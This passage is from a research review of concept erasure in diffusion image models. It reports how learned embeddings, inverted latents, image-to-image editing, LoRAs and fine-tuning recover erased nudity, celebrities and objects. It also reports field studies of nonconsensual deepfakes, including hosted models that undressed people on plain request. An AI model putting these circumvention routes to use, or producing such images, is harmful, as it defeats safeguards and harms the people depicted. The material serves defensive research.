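$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{z_t-a_tz_{\text{ref}}}{b_t}=\epsilon+\frac{a_t}{b_t}\,(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}})$$

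The training target is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to remove the concept as if it were noise. VisualErase trains the model to do this both with the source picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. It also trains the model to process the counterparts as the original model would, which limits damage to other content.

The team tested VisualErase on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six kinds of altered prompt or embedding, and with one test that uses a picture of the concept instead of text. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the picture test recovered the concept.

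| Method | Van Gogh's style | One celebrity | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76 | 100 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 60 | 96 | 39.0 |
| STEREO | 46 | 94 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 6 | 0 |

STEREO had blocked nearly all the text-based attempts, so tests that vary only the text prompt would have made it look almost perfect. VisualErase did well in both kinds of test. At worst, 8% of text-based attempts against it were counted as successful, for the celebrity, and the team judged that none of those pictures resembled her.

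In another experiment on Van Gogh's style, the team used the same training method but varied which weights training could change. The table again shows the percentage of attempts that recovered the style.

| Weights changed | Optimised prompts | No text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values only | 2 | 46 |
| All of cross-attention | 0 | 2 |
| Self-attention only | 6 | 0 |
| All attention layers | 0 | 0 |

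With 50 attempts per test, a difference of 2 points is a single picture, but 46% is a clear failure. That result is also the most relevant to image prompts, because UCE edits the keys and values. With an empty prompt, these are the same for every picture, so changing them probably gives the model little ability to respond to a picture's content. The training prompts also mattered. When the team trained only with the source pictures' prompts, 66% of attempts without text recovered the style, compared with 2% when it trained only with the empty prompt.

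This is the best evidence so far that an erasure can work without relying on text, but it covers only one old model and three concepts, and the same group devised both the method and the text-free test. The nudity results also depend on a classifier the team chose because NudeNet often flagged censored pictures, and some of VisualErase's outputs contain blurred patches where nudity would have been.

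VisualErase might resist image prompts better than UCE because, when erasing styles and celebrities, it changes the queries that IP-Adapter shares and the self-attention layers that process the combined result. But its training never includes the vectors that IP-Adapter adds. A developer would also need, as with Co-Erasing, pictures of the unwanted content to make the pairs.

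## Starting from an existing picture

An image-prompt adapter passes a picture's features to the denoiser through attention layers. In image-to-image generation, the denoiser starts from a latent made from the picture. The weights stay the same, and the latent can already contain content that a developer has erased from the model before the prompt has any effect.

### How much of the picture survives

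Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced the method as a way to turn rough coloured strokes into a realistic picture without training a new model. The software adds noise to the supplied picture and runs the denoiser from that point:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the latent of the supplied picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise. As noise is added, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1 to close to 0, where the latent is almost entirely noise. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$, the original is multiplied by 0.5, which halves its amplitude, and the noise is multiplied by about 0.87.

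The noise is then stronger than the picture at any single position, but it averages out over larger areas. Across a patch of 8 × 8 positions, the average of the noise is typically about 0.87 ÷ 8, or 0.11, while the picture's average keeps half its original value. Large shapes and areas of colour therefore survive, and the denoiser adds new detail within the picture's existing layout.

Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the original. With enough noise, image-to-image can remove a concept. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, used this method to replace the faces of six celebrities, but it also changed other parts of the pictures unless the prompt described in detail what to keep.

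### Inpainting and latent inversion

Inpainting redraws one part of a picture and keeps the rest. Let the mask $M$ be 1 where the software should redraw and 0 elsewhere. At each step, the software can restore the original outside the mask, with the amount of noise that belongs to that step:

$$x_t\leftarrow M\odot x_t^{\text{new}}+(1-M)\odot\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\bigr)$$

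The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The surroundings influence what the denoiser draws in the gap, as Lu and colleagues' inpainting test showed. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025) describes a version in which the software starts from a partly noised copy of the picture, so the old content can also influence what is drawn there.

Latent inversion works out a starting latent from which the denoiser will redraw a given picture. A common version relies on DDIM, a way of running the denoiser without fresh randomness. Each DDIM step uses the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ to work out the clean picture, then mixes that picture with a smaller amount of the same noise:

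$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

Inversion applies the same rule in the other direction, with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$, until the latent looks like pure noise. The pattern of this apparent noise still contains the picture, which ordinary image-to-image would have lost at that noise level, so editing programs use inversion to change one detail and preserve the rest.

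### Editing by instruction

Das and colleagues note that companies now offer services that edit a picture according to a written instruction. Open models such as Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein can also edit pictures. Such models usually start from pure noise and receive the supplied picture, free of noise, as a separate input at every step, so $\bar\alpha_t$ no longer limits how much of the original can survive. They are trained to keep whatever the instruction does not mention.

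That makes faces easier to preserve, but it also lets developers train the model to handle uploaded pictures safely before release. Black Forest Labs, for example, includes uploaded pictures in its safety fine-tuning. The experiments in the rest of this section use versions of Stable Diffusion from before this change, so their percentages may not apply to instruction-based editors.

### Ten objects and three kinds of input

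*M-ErasureBench*, from December 2025, is the broadest comparison of these routes. The researchers erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They used ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small added modules against prompts optimised to bring the concept back. They then tried to generate each concept from text, learned embeddings and inverted latents.

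To learn an embedding, a program freezes the model and adjusts a single new text vector $e$ until the denoiser predicts the noise in a reference picture as well as possible:

$$e^*=\arg\min_e\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,[c,e])\bigr\|_2^2$$

where $[c,e]$ is the prompt with the new vector inserted. Stable Diffusion itself had made the reference pictures, 150 for each object. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a detector found the erased object. The unedited model scored 96.1% on plain text.

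| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Optimised text | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent inverted on the original model, no text | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, no text | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler's training against optimised text helped against optimised text and partly against embeddings, but not against latents inverted on the erased model. Cars were the hardest object to erase and still appeared in 44% to 59% of pictures with plain text, depending on the method.

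The paper describes access to the erased model's weights as rarely realistic and so treats the fourth row as an extreme case. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but the fourth and sixth rows are the normal case with open weights.

### Copying and remembering

The paper concludes that current methods disrupt the link between words and pictures without fully erasing the concept. The embedding results support this well. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding has 768 numbers and a latent has 16,384, so the embedding cannot hold a whole picture in any detail. Since each picture also starts from new random noise, most of its content must come from the erased model.

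The results for inverted latents are harder to interpret because the latent contains the picture. If the noise estimate is the same in both directions, a DDIM step exactly cancels the inversion step before it, whatever the estimate was. Even a denoiser that always output 0 would pass the test, because inversion would shrink every number in the latent and generation would enlarge it again by the same factor, restoring the aeroplane. Real estimates differ slightly between the two directions, but the 93% to 95% in the last row could still come largely from copying.

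This may also explain why inversion worked best without text. With an empty prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions are the same, so classifier-free guidance has no effect and generation stays close to the inversion path. With the prompt "image", the rates on the erased models fell to between 71% and 77%.

Latents inverted on the original model are better evidence. The useless denoiser would turn such a latent into something close to noise, because it could not retrace the original model's steps. An erased model that draws the object must therefore still respond to the latent much as the original did. UCE changed the model's behaviour less than ESD did. Its 95.2% fits its design, since UCE edits only the matrices that process text and has little effect when there is no text.

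Das and colleagues take a stricter view of erasure, and argue that a model that has truly lost a concept should not produce it under any circumstances. They tested how well three edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could rebuild generated pictures of nudity, two copyrighted characters and the six celebrities. The edits were made with UCE, MACE and Moderator, which uses task vectors. The edited models generally rebuilt the pictures about as well as the unedited model, and sometimes better. But the inversion method also records the noise it needs at each step, which makes copying even easier, and a system that only copies its input would fail their standard too.

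Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, added a condition that excludes the crudest copying. They required the inverted latent to resemble the random noise from which the model normally starts. The useless denoiser would fail, because its latent would be a faint copy of the picture. To measure the resemblance, the team computed how likely each latent would be as random noise, then compared erased concepts with ordinary photographs:

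$$d=\frac{\text{distance from random noise, erased concept}}{\text{distance from random noise, ordinary photographs}}$$

A value of 1 means the two are equally plausible starting points, and a large value would suggest successful erasure. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, the highest value was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many values were close to those of the unedited model, and the erased models rebuilt the pictures accurately. The team also found at least ten distinct starting latents for each picture it examined this way, so blocking one would achieve little.

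To test how far this ability extends, they cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and had a model with the concept of churches erased invert and rebuild the result. After they put the squares back in order, a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001, although its CLIP similarity to the word "church" had fallen by only 10%. The squared error was roughly ten times that of a typical good reconstruction, and the starting latent was less plausible. The erased model therefore rebuilds natural pictures better than scrambled ones, but what it learned about edges, textures and lighting in general may account for that, even if it retains nothing about churches.

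None of these studies includes the most useful comparison, a model that never trained on the concept. If that model rebuilt a church just as well, the reconstruction would not show whether an erasure had worked.

### When the copied part is the harm

A model's output may come from what it learned in training or be copied from the input picture. The difference matters a great deal when judging whether the model can generate new content, because a copy gives the user little they did not already have. It matters less when the harm lies in altering a photograph of a real person, because the photograph supplies the likeness and the model only has to preserve the face while changing something else.

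Erasing names from a model does not protect people whose existing pictures are edited. A developer can erase a list of celebrities, but the model never learned the names of most people who appear in abusive edits. Erasure also failed to protect the celebrities in Das and colleagues' tests, where a detector still recognised them in more than 80% of the rebuilt pictures.

Das and colleagues propose a program called AntiMirror, which checks the finished picture for a celebrity's face and, if it finds one, slightly reshapes features such as the nose and lips without changing the background. The program works however the face got into the picture, but only for people the detector can recognise, and only if someone runs it.

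An abusive edit also adds something that was not in the photograph, which the model has to generate. Erasing nudity from the model can therefore still help when erasing identities cannot, provided the erasure works during an edit.

### Replacing part of the latent with noise

The *M-ErasureBench* researchers' repair, IRECE, attacks the copied content directly. Partway through generation, the program uses cross-attention maps to find where the erased concept appears. It marks those positions in a mask $M$ and replaces them with new noise $\xi$:

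$$x_t^*=(1-M)\odot x_t+M\odot\xi$$

The erased model then continues from $x_t^*$. Without the object's outline to follow, it usually fills the marked area with background or something else. Intervening too early disrupts the whole composition, while intervening too late leaves the denoiser too few steps to blend in the new area.

The worst rates came from latents inverted on the erased model with no text. IRECE lowered these rates from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Its success varied widely between objects. With UCE, trucks still appeared in 27% of pictures and cars in 82%.

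The main version of IRECE takes its maps from an unedited copy of Stable Diffusion, because that model still connects the object's name to its appearance. A hosted service can keep that copy on its own servers, but a developer who released it with an open model would give users the model that the erasure was meant to replace. Users could switch IRECE off anyway.

### Erasing when the prompt is silent

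In *ACE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) put the protection into the weights instead. They observed that an editing program could still add sunglasses to a picture of Pikachu after ESD had erased the character. This was possible because ESD changes the denoiser's estimate for prompts that name Pikachu, and a request to add sunglasses doesn't name him.

ACE (Anti-Editing Concept Erasure) also changes the estimate for an empty prompt. It moves that estimate towards the unwanted concept $c$:

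$$\tilde\epsilon_u=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)+\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Classifier-free guidance pushes the picture away from the unprompted estimate, so if that estimate leans towards Pikachu, guidance pushes the picture away from Pikachu whatever the user types.

Suppose the original model's estimate is 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 for "Pikachu" and 0.4 for the requested edit. At a guidance strength of 3, the software would normally use 0.2 + 3 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.8. With $\eta=1$, ACE raises the unprompted estimate to 0.5, so the software uses 0.5 + 3 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.2. ACE therefore lowers the result by 0.6, whereas the "Pikachu" prompt raises the original model's estimate.

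A model trained only this way might draw Pikachu unprompted and get worse at drawing similar characters. ACE therefore also subtracts a little of the guidance for a randomly chosen related character, and trains the model to keep drawing such characters as before.

The team tested ten cartoon characters with two editing programs. LEDITS++ added details such as sunglasses, while MasaCtrl changed a character's pose using prompts that named the character. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the edited picture and the erased character's name, where lower is better.

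| Model | LEDITS++ | MasaCtrl |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.310 | 0.245 |
| RECE | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| ACE | 0.274 | 0.196 |

ESD and RECE had some effect when the prompt contained the name and almost none when it did not, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. With AdvUnlearn, LEDITS++ hardly changed any picture, including those of other characters, so the score of 0.310 reflects a nearly unchanged original rather than a successful edit. ACE did best with both programs and hardly affected other characters. Its score with LEDITS++ is above 0.25, the level at which Das and colleagues count a concept as present, so many of those edits probably still showed the character. But scores from the two papers are only roughly comparable.

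ACE also depends on guidance, and users of an open model can change the guidance strength. The method would have to be adapted for fast models that do not compute a separate estimate without the prompt.

### Adding nudity to a harmless picture

*ForceForget* (2026) tests both removing nudity that is already in a picture and preventing the model from adding it. The method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 with reinforcement learning, rewarding pictures that a classifier labels as safe and pictures that match either a cleaned-up description of their own content or a description of a clothed person. A small extra layer also changes the last few positions of the text embedding.

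The researchers ran image-to-image with prompts for nudity, starting from either 800 generated nude pictures or one generated picture of a clothed person. The table gives the percentage of results in which NudeNet found nudity, so lower is better.

| Method | Clothed starting picture | Nude starting picture |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 40.8 | 81.2 |
| RECE | 39.4 | 71.4 |
| ESD | 12.8 | 87.6 |
| MACE | 9.0 | 91.6 |
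| Co-Erasing | 6.2 | 90.3 |
| ForceForget | 0.0 | 3.6 |

Most of the methods let existing nudity through but often avoided adding it. SafeGen, which edits self-attention using pictures, and RECE failed in about 40% of the attempts that started from the clothed picture. Those attempts more closely match the abuse of real photographs, but all 500 results for each method came from the same picture. The paper also gives no figures for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of ESD's low rate of 12.8% is due to erasure.

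ForceForget's success with nude pictures is surprising because the method works through the text. Its training may explain this result. ESD trains the model to move away from nudity, whereas ForceForget rewards it for showing clothed people, so a prompt for nudity may pull the picture towards clothing. If so, the protection could be weaker when the prompt is empty or harmless, but the researchers did not test this.

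Wang and colleagues tested inpainting on 200 generated pictures of men and women. NudeNet found 30 exposed body parts per 100 pictures before any editing. After edits using prompts mostly for nudity or revealing clothes, it found 81 per 100 with the unmodified inpainting model, 40 with ACE and 38 with AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn, which retrains only the text encoder, probably did well here because the unwanted content had to come from the prompt.

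Erasure aimed at text may therefore reduce abusive edits of ordinary photographs even though it fails to remove what a picture already contains. The evidence comes from images of generated people and from old models. ForceForget also reports good results on SDXL with text prompts, but its extra layer does not fit FLUX's shared attention layers without changes.

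## What circulates on model-sharing sites and forums

Laboratory tests show how an add-on can affect a safeguard, but not how often people use add-ons to get around one. Several research teams have looked for evidence of this use on model-sharing sites and on forums where people share the results. The teams counted different things, including files, pictures, posts and requests, and none could see what people do with a file on their own computers.

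### Models of real people

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models made to reproduce a real person's appearance. They first collected records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. About 80% were LoRAs.

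Downloads were spread widely, with the 100 most popular models, 97 of which depicted women, accounting for only about a tenth of the total. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploading was more concentrated. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded such a model, one uploaded 975 and about half uploaded only one. Tips can't have been much of a motive, since they totaled about $1,500 across all the models.

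The team then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or FLUX from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with very few downloads. They classed 2,083 as likeness models, 96% of them depicting women, and found no sign that the people depicted had consented. Likeness models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the FLUX models. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to FLUX's quality and the ease of training LoRAs for it, though their main evidence is the timing.

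These figures count likeness models whether or not people use them to make NCII. For ethical reasons, the team generated no pictures, so it inferred each model's purpose from its labels. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such labels off. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because one person may download hundreds of files and never open them while another makes thousands of pictures with one. During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops closed image generators.

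The sample included 197 likeness models on Hugging Face. Users later re-uploaded more than 5,000 such models there after Civitai banned them in 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026) covers the same two years on Civitai, using records of 40.6 million pictures and 231,252 models. A flag that marks models of real people appeared on 33,804 adapters, or 15% of all adapters on the site. That is close to the number of "Celebrity" models, and the two sets probably overlap heavily.

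To find out who these people were, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked a language model for each person's likely profession and country. They counted 16,078 different people. Actors were the largest group, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. They dropped names the model could not identify, so people without a public profile are probably under-represented.

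### Sexual content across a whole site

Most files on Civitai don't depict a real person. Wagner and Cetinic also studied the rest of the site's content and found that the share of new pictures Civitai marked as unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This is a broad category. It covers everything above the mildest of Civitai's five levels, including revealing clothes and some violence.

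The classifiers behind such labels also flag pictures of women too readily. This bias could inflate the percentages, but it would explain a near doubling only if the classifiers or the mix of pictures had also changed. In a sample of about 40,000 pictures, another classifier labeled six women for every man and estimated their average ages at 24 for the women and 31 for the men.

Makers may introduce some of the sexual content in LoRAs unintentionally. Each training picture needs a caption, and many makers use a program to write them. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded files and could identify the captioning program for about 11,000. More than 70% of those had captions typical of programs trained on an anime picture board, whose vocabulary includes many sexual terms but few terms for most other subjects. People also use these programs on photographs, and 43% of the likeness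 adapters contained such captions.

About half of the files with readable captions included at least one sexual term, and 5.6% included terms for sexualised depictions of children. A program generated the captions from the images, so some of these terms will be mistakes. But a LoRA learns from its captions even when they are wrong, so one made for a hairstyle or a pose could link that hairstyle or pose to sexual content. Nobody has tested how often this happens.

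### Makers, teachers and requesters

The forum studies show that few people need technical skill. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 4chan comments and 78,308 Reddit submissions posted between June and November 2025. They read several hundred posts by hand to identify the roles people play: some make pictures, some teach, some ask for pictures or files, some advertise paid services, and others mostly comment. They then trained a classifier to label the 4chan comments by role.

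Teaching made up only 1.3% of the comments, but it may matter more than that share suggests. Among the few people who used a consistent name, 71 began by commenting or asking and later posted pictures of their own. Of these, 40 had first exchanged messages with a teacher. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that teachers help turn onlookers into makers. That is plausible, but people who stay on a forum long enough to learn a skill will run into teachers anyway, and the study doesn't report how many of those who never made a picture had also exchanged messages with a teacher.

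The guides that users shared contained 156 LoRAs depicting 141 celebrities, all women. About 90% of forum members' reactions to a shared LoRA were positive, but members thought less of commercial services that produce a fake nude from an uploaded photograph. Those services had a separate audience, reached mostly through advertising. The team found 3,683 submissions mentioning one of 54 such services, and two-thirds of the users who mentioned one also posted a link that could earn them credit for recruiting customers.

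Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another part of 4chan, where people post photographs for others to alter. In 41 days in early 2026, they counted 24,105 sexual images and videos that they classed as fakes of real people. Sixty-one users with consistent names posted a fifth of them, and one of these users posted 780. Some of the 61 chose whose pictures to accept, and a few asked for the victim's name and her relationship to the requester. Seventeen also gave technical advice.

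The two studies report very different success rates for requests. Medeiros and colleagues found that 0.4% of 17,702 requests received a reply with a picture, while Cui and colleagues found a matching fake for 22.6% of 16,876. Part of the difference is real, because Cui and colleagues studied a place that exists for requests. The methods also differ. Medeiros and colleagues did not look at images and relied on a text classifier that missed many replies, which would make their rate too low. Cui and colleagues compared faces and counted a request as answered if a fake of the same person appeared anywhere in the discussion, even if its maker had not been responding to that request.

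Anonymity also limits both studies. More than 90% of the posts have no consistent name attached, so a handful of people could have made many of them. Neither team could see private groups, where some members said they shared their more extreme material.

### Ready-made editing tools

People who use a tool on a website don't need their own LoRA or someone to teach them. Hugging Face hosts many such tools, called Spaces, which are web pages that run a model for the visitor. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examines these Spaces.

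They first asked the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. The test used only one request and nine models, which were not a random sample, but it shows what a visitor is likely to find at the top of the list.

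Next, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, usually with the checker that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion. None checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method can miss a filter that runs on another company's server, and it does not measure restraint trained into a model's weights.

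Finally, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classed 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50) concerned a minor. Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone.

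Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the tools for sexual use, but it could also be too high for Hugging Face as a whole. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count separately. People whose requests fail elsewhere may also move from Space to Space. The researchers kept no information about users, so they can't say how many people sent the requests. They also don't know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

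AI Forensics informed Hugging Face before publication and took some of the company's comments into account. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the seven-of-nine result in a letter to Hugging Face. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and French authorities.

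### Celebrities and private individuals

Whether the typical victim is famous depends on what a team counts. The table gives the share of well-known people in six samples.

| What the team counted | Study | Well-known people |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAs in forum guides | Medeiros and colleagues | 100% |
| Forum requests that named a type of target | Medeiros and colleagues | about 97% |
| Fake sexual images | Cui and colleagues | 47% |
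| Fake sexual videos | Cui and colleagues | 40% |
| Forum requests, including photographs | Cui and colleagues | 25% |
| Requests to photo-editing tools | Bouchaud and Semenzin | 3.6% |

The studies use different definitions. Cui and colleagues count anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, and their classifier was right about 88% of the time. The text classifier that Medeiros and colleagues used would also miss a request consisting of a photograph and a few words. But the studies' results differ too much for definitions alone to explain.

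Cui and colleagues offer a likely reason. Training a likeness LoRA takes a collection of good photographs, which are easy to find for an actor but harder for a classmate. An editing tool needs only one photograph. LoRAs therefore circulate mostly for famous women, while editing tools expose anyone whose photograph is online. Removing likeness LoRAs from a site would help famous women more than other people with photographs online.

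The same researchers also describe a rise in the share of targets who are private individuals, from 4.7% in earlier work to 56% in theirs. That comparison is weak because the earlier figure comes from a marketplace whose rules allowed only celebrities. Private individuals may already have been common targets elsewhere.

Data from schools and child-protection bodies confirm that many victims are not public figures. Medeiros and colleagues cite incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. One North American case had more than 60 alleged victims. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate CSAM from prompts or uploaded pictures. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their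 school. Wagner and Cetinic cite research linking some cases to suicide and to the killing of women. None of these figures separates open models from closed ones, or pictures made with an add-on from those made without one.

### Add-on, base model or operator

An open generator can produce a sexual picture of a real person because an add-on defeated a safeguard, because the base model never had an effective one, or because whoever ran the software applied no checks. These causes have different remedies, but field studies often don't distinguish between them. Cui and colleagues, for example, blame open models "lacking safety guardrails", but also report that the leading video model's developers filtered its training data and that users can still fine-tune it to produce sexual content.

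Likeness LoRAs usually have no safeguard to defeat, because few developers have tried to stop their models from learning new faces. Research that Cui and colleagues cite found that Stable Diffusion models produce sexual pictures from simple prompts but are worse at depicting a named person without further training. A likeness LoRA adds that person's identity to a base model that can already produce nudity. Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* describes such a case, in which forum users combined LoRAs with unmoderated models on their own computers to make NCII of several competitors at the 2026 Winter Olympics.

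Wagner and Cetinic ran one of the few direct comparisons between base models and the models users build from them. They prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai, most of them fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man. The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore work clothes. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL showed the same bias less strongly. Fine-tuning had evidently increased sexual content, but some of the ten models were made to produce it, and the originals had only weak safeguards.

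Video is the most likely example of add-ons defeating a safeguard. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the 8,203 videos in Cui and colleagues' collection to one open-weight model, the one whose developers had filtered its training data. If the filter worked, most of those videos must have come from fine-tuned versions or LoRAs. But Friedrich and colleagues found that filtered image models still produce some unsafe pictures, and nobody has measured what unsafe content this video model can produce without fine-tuning or LoRAs. The detector estimates which base model produced a video but can't detect whether an add-on was loaded.

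The same detector attributed 36% of the wholly generated celebrity pictures to SDXL, compared with 18% of those showing private individuals. This difference is consistent with people using likeness LoRAs for celebrities, since many of the LoRAs that forum users share are made for SDXL. The gap was smaller for video, where the leading model accounted for 61% of celebrity videos and 71% of the others. A video model can animate a single photograph, so the same method works for famous and unknown victims.

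Cui and colleagues also followed 4,216 links to models that forum users had shared. The publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, including 864 likeness LoRAs. Nearly two-thirds of the sexual models on the main archive had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. The links show which models people could use, but no study has matched them to the pictures, which are the only evidence of what people did use.

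The AI Forensics audit of Spaces is the best evidence of missing checks by operators. Seven of the nine models it tested produced the picture in response to a plain request, so visitors had no safeguards to bypass. The test doesn't show whether the developers' original releases would have done the same, because the person who set up a Space could have loaded a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. Repeating the request with each original release would show whether it also produces the picture. In either case, an output checker on the server could have blocked the picture, since visitors to a Space don't control the software.

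Closed models can fail in the same way. The US company xAI runs Grok on its own servers, and users can't add LoRAs to it. Yet the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children (cited by Cui and colleagues). On the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok accounted for 13% of references to models and Stable Diffusion for 12%.

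## Safety edits designed to survive later changes

People who download a base model often train it further or add other people's LoRAs, and the developer can't control either. Several research groups have therefore designed erasures meant to survive these changes. *Erased but Recoverable*, which reported that a LoRA trained on images of a dog brought back some erased guns, calls this property erasure persistence. The paper treats persistence as a third test of an erasure, alongside whether the concept is gone at release and whether the model still draws everything else well.

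The usual quality checks don't reveal whether a safety edit has survived later training. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took models edited with 11 erasure methods and fine-tuned them on harmless pictures. Picture quality improved for all 11, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before, even where unsafe content had returned.

A developer's own updates can undo an edit too. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a network to generate an erasing LoRA for each prompt, and trained it to erase 14 concepts one after another. When nudity came last, a detector found 332 exposed body parts in a standard set of test images, compared with 621 for the unedited model. It found 666 when nudity came first, so training on the other 13 concepts had undone the nudity erasure.

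### Rehearsing the later training

ResAlign, which Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, rehearses fine-tuning while the erasure is still under way. The program repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the partly edited model, measures how much harmful ability has returned, and adjusts the original to make that return smaller. It minimises

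$$H(\theta)+\alpha\,U(\theta)+\beta\,\bigl[H(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}})-H(\theta)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights to be released and $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$ those of the fine-tuned copy. $H$ is lower when the model is worse at drawing a set of inappropriate pictures, $U$ measures unwanted change on harmless prompts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The last term is the new one.

To reduce that term, the program has to know how a change in $\theta$ would alter $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$, and tracing this through every step of fine-tuning would take too much memory. ResAlign instead assumes that fine-tuning finds weights that suit the new pictures but stay close to where they started:

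$$\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

$L_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the error on the new pictures, and a larger $\gamma$ lets the weights move further. Suppose a model has one weight, the value $a$ fits the new pictures best, $L_{\mathrm{FT}}=\tfrac12(\theta'-a)^2$ and $\gamma=1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}=(a+\theta)/2$. Moving the released weight by 1 therefore moves the fine-tuned weight by ½, so the program can use a problem that appears after fine-tuning to work out how to correct the weight before release.

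Nobody knows in advance how users will train a model, so ResAlign varies the pictures and training methods in its rehearsals. Most of the benefit comes from this variety. After later training on harmless pictures, 22.7% of test pictures were sexual without rehearsal and 18.3% with a single fixed kind of rehearsal. Varying the pictures cut the figure to 3.2%, and also varying the training method cut it to 1.9%.

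The next table compares ResAlign with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It shows the percentage of images generated from sexual prompts in which NudeNet detected nudity, before and after full fine-tuning on two harmless datasets. The rate for the unedited model was 36.0%.

| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
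| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

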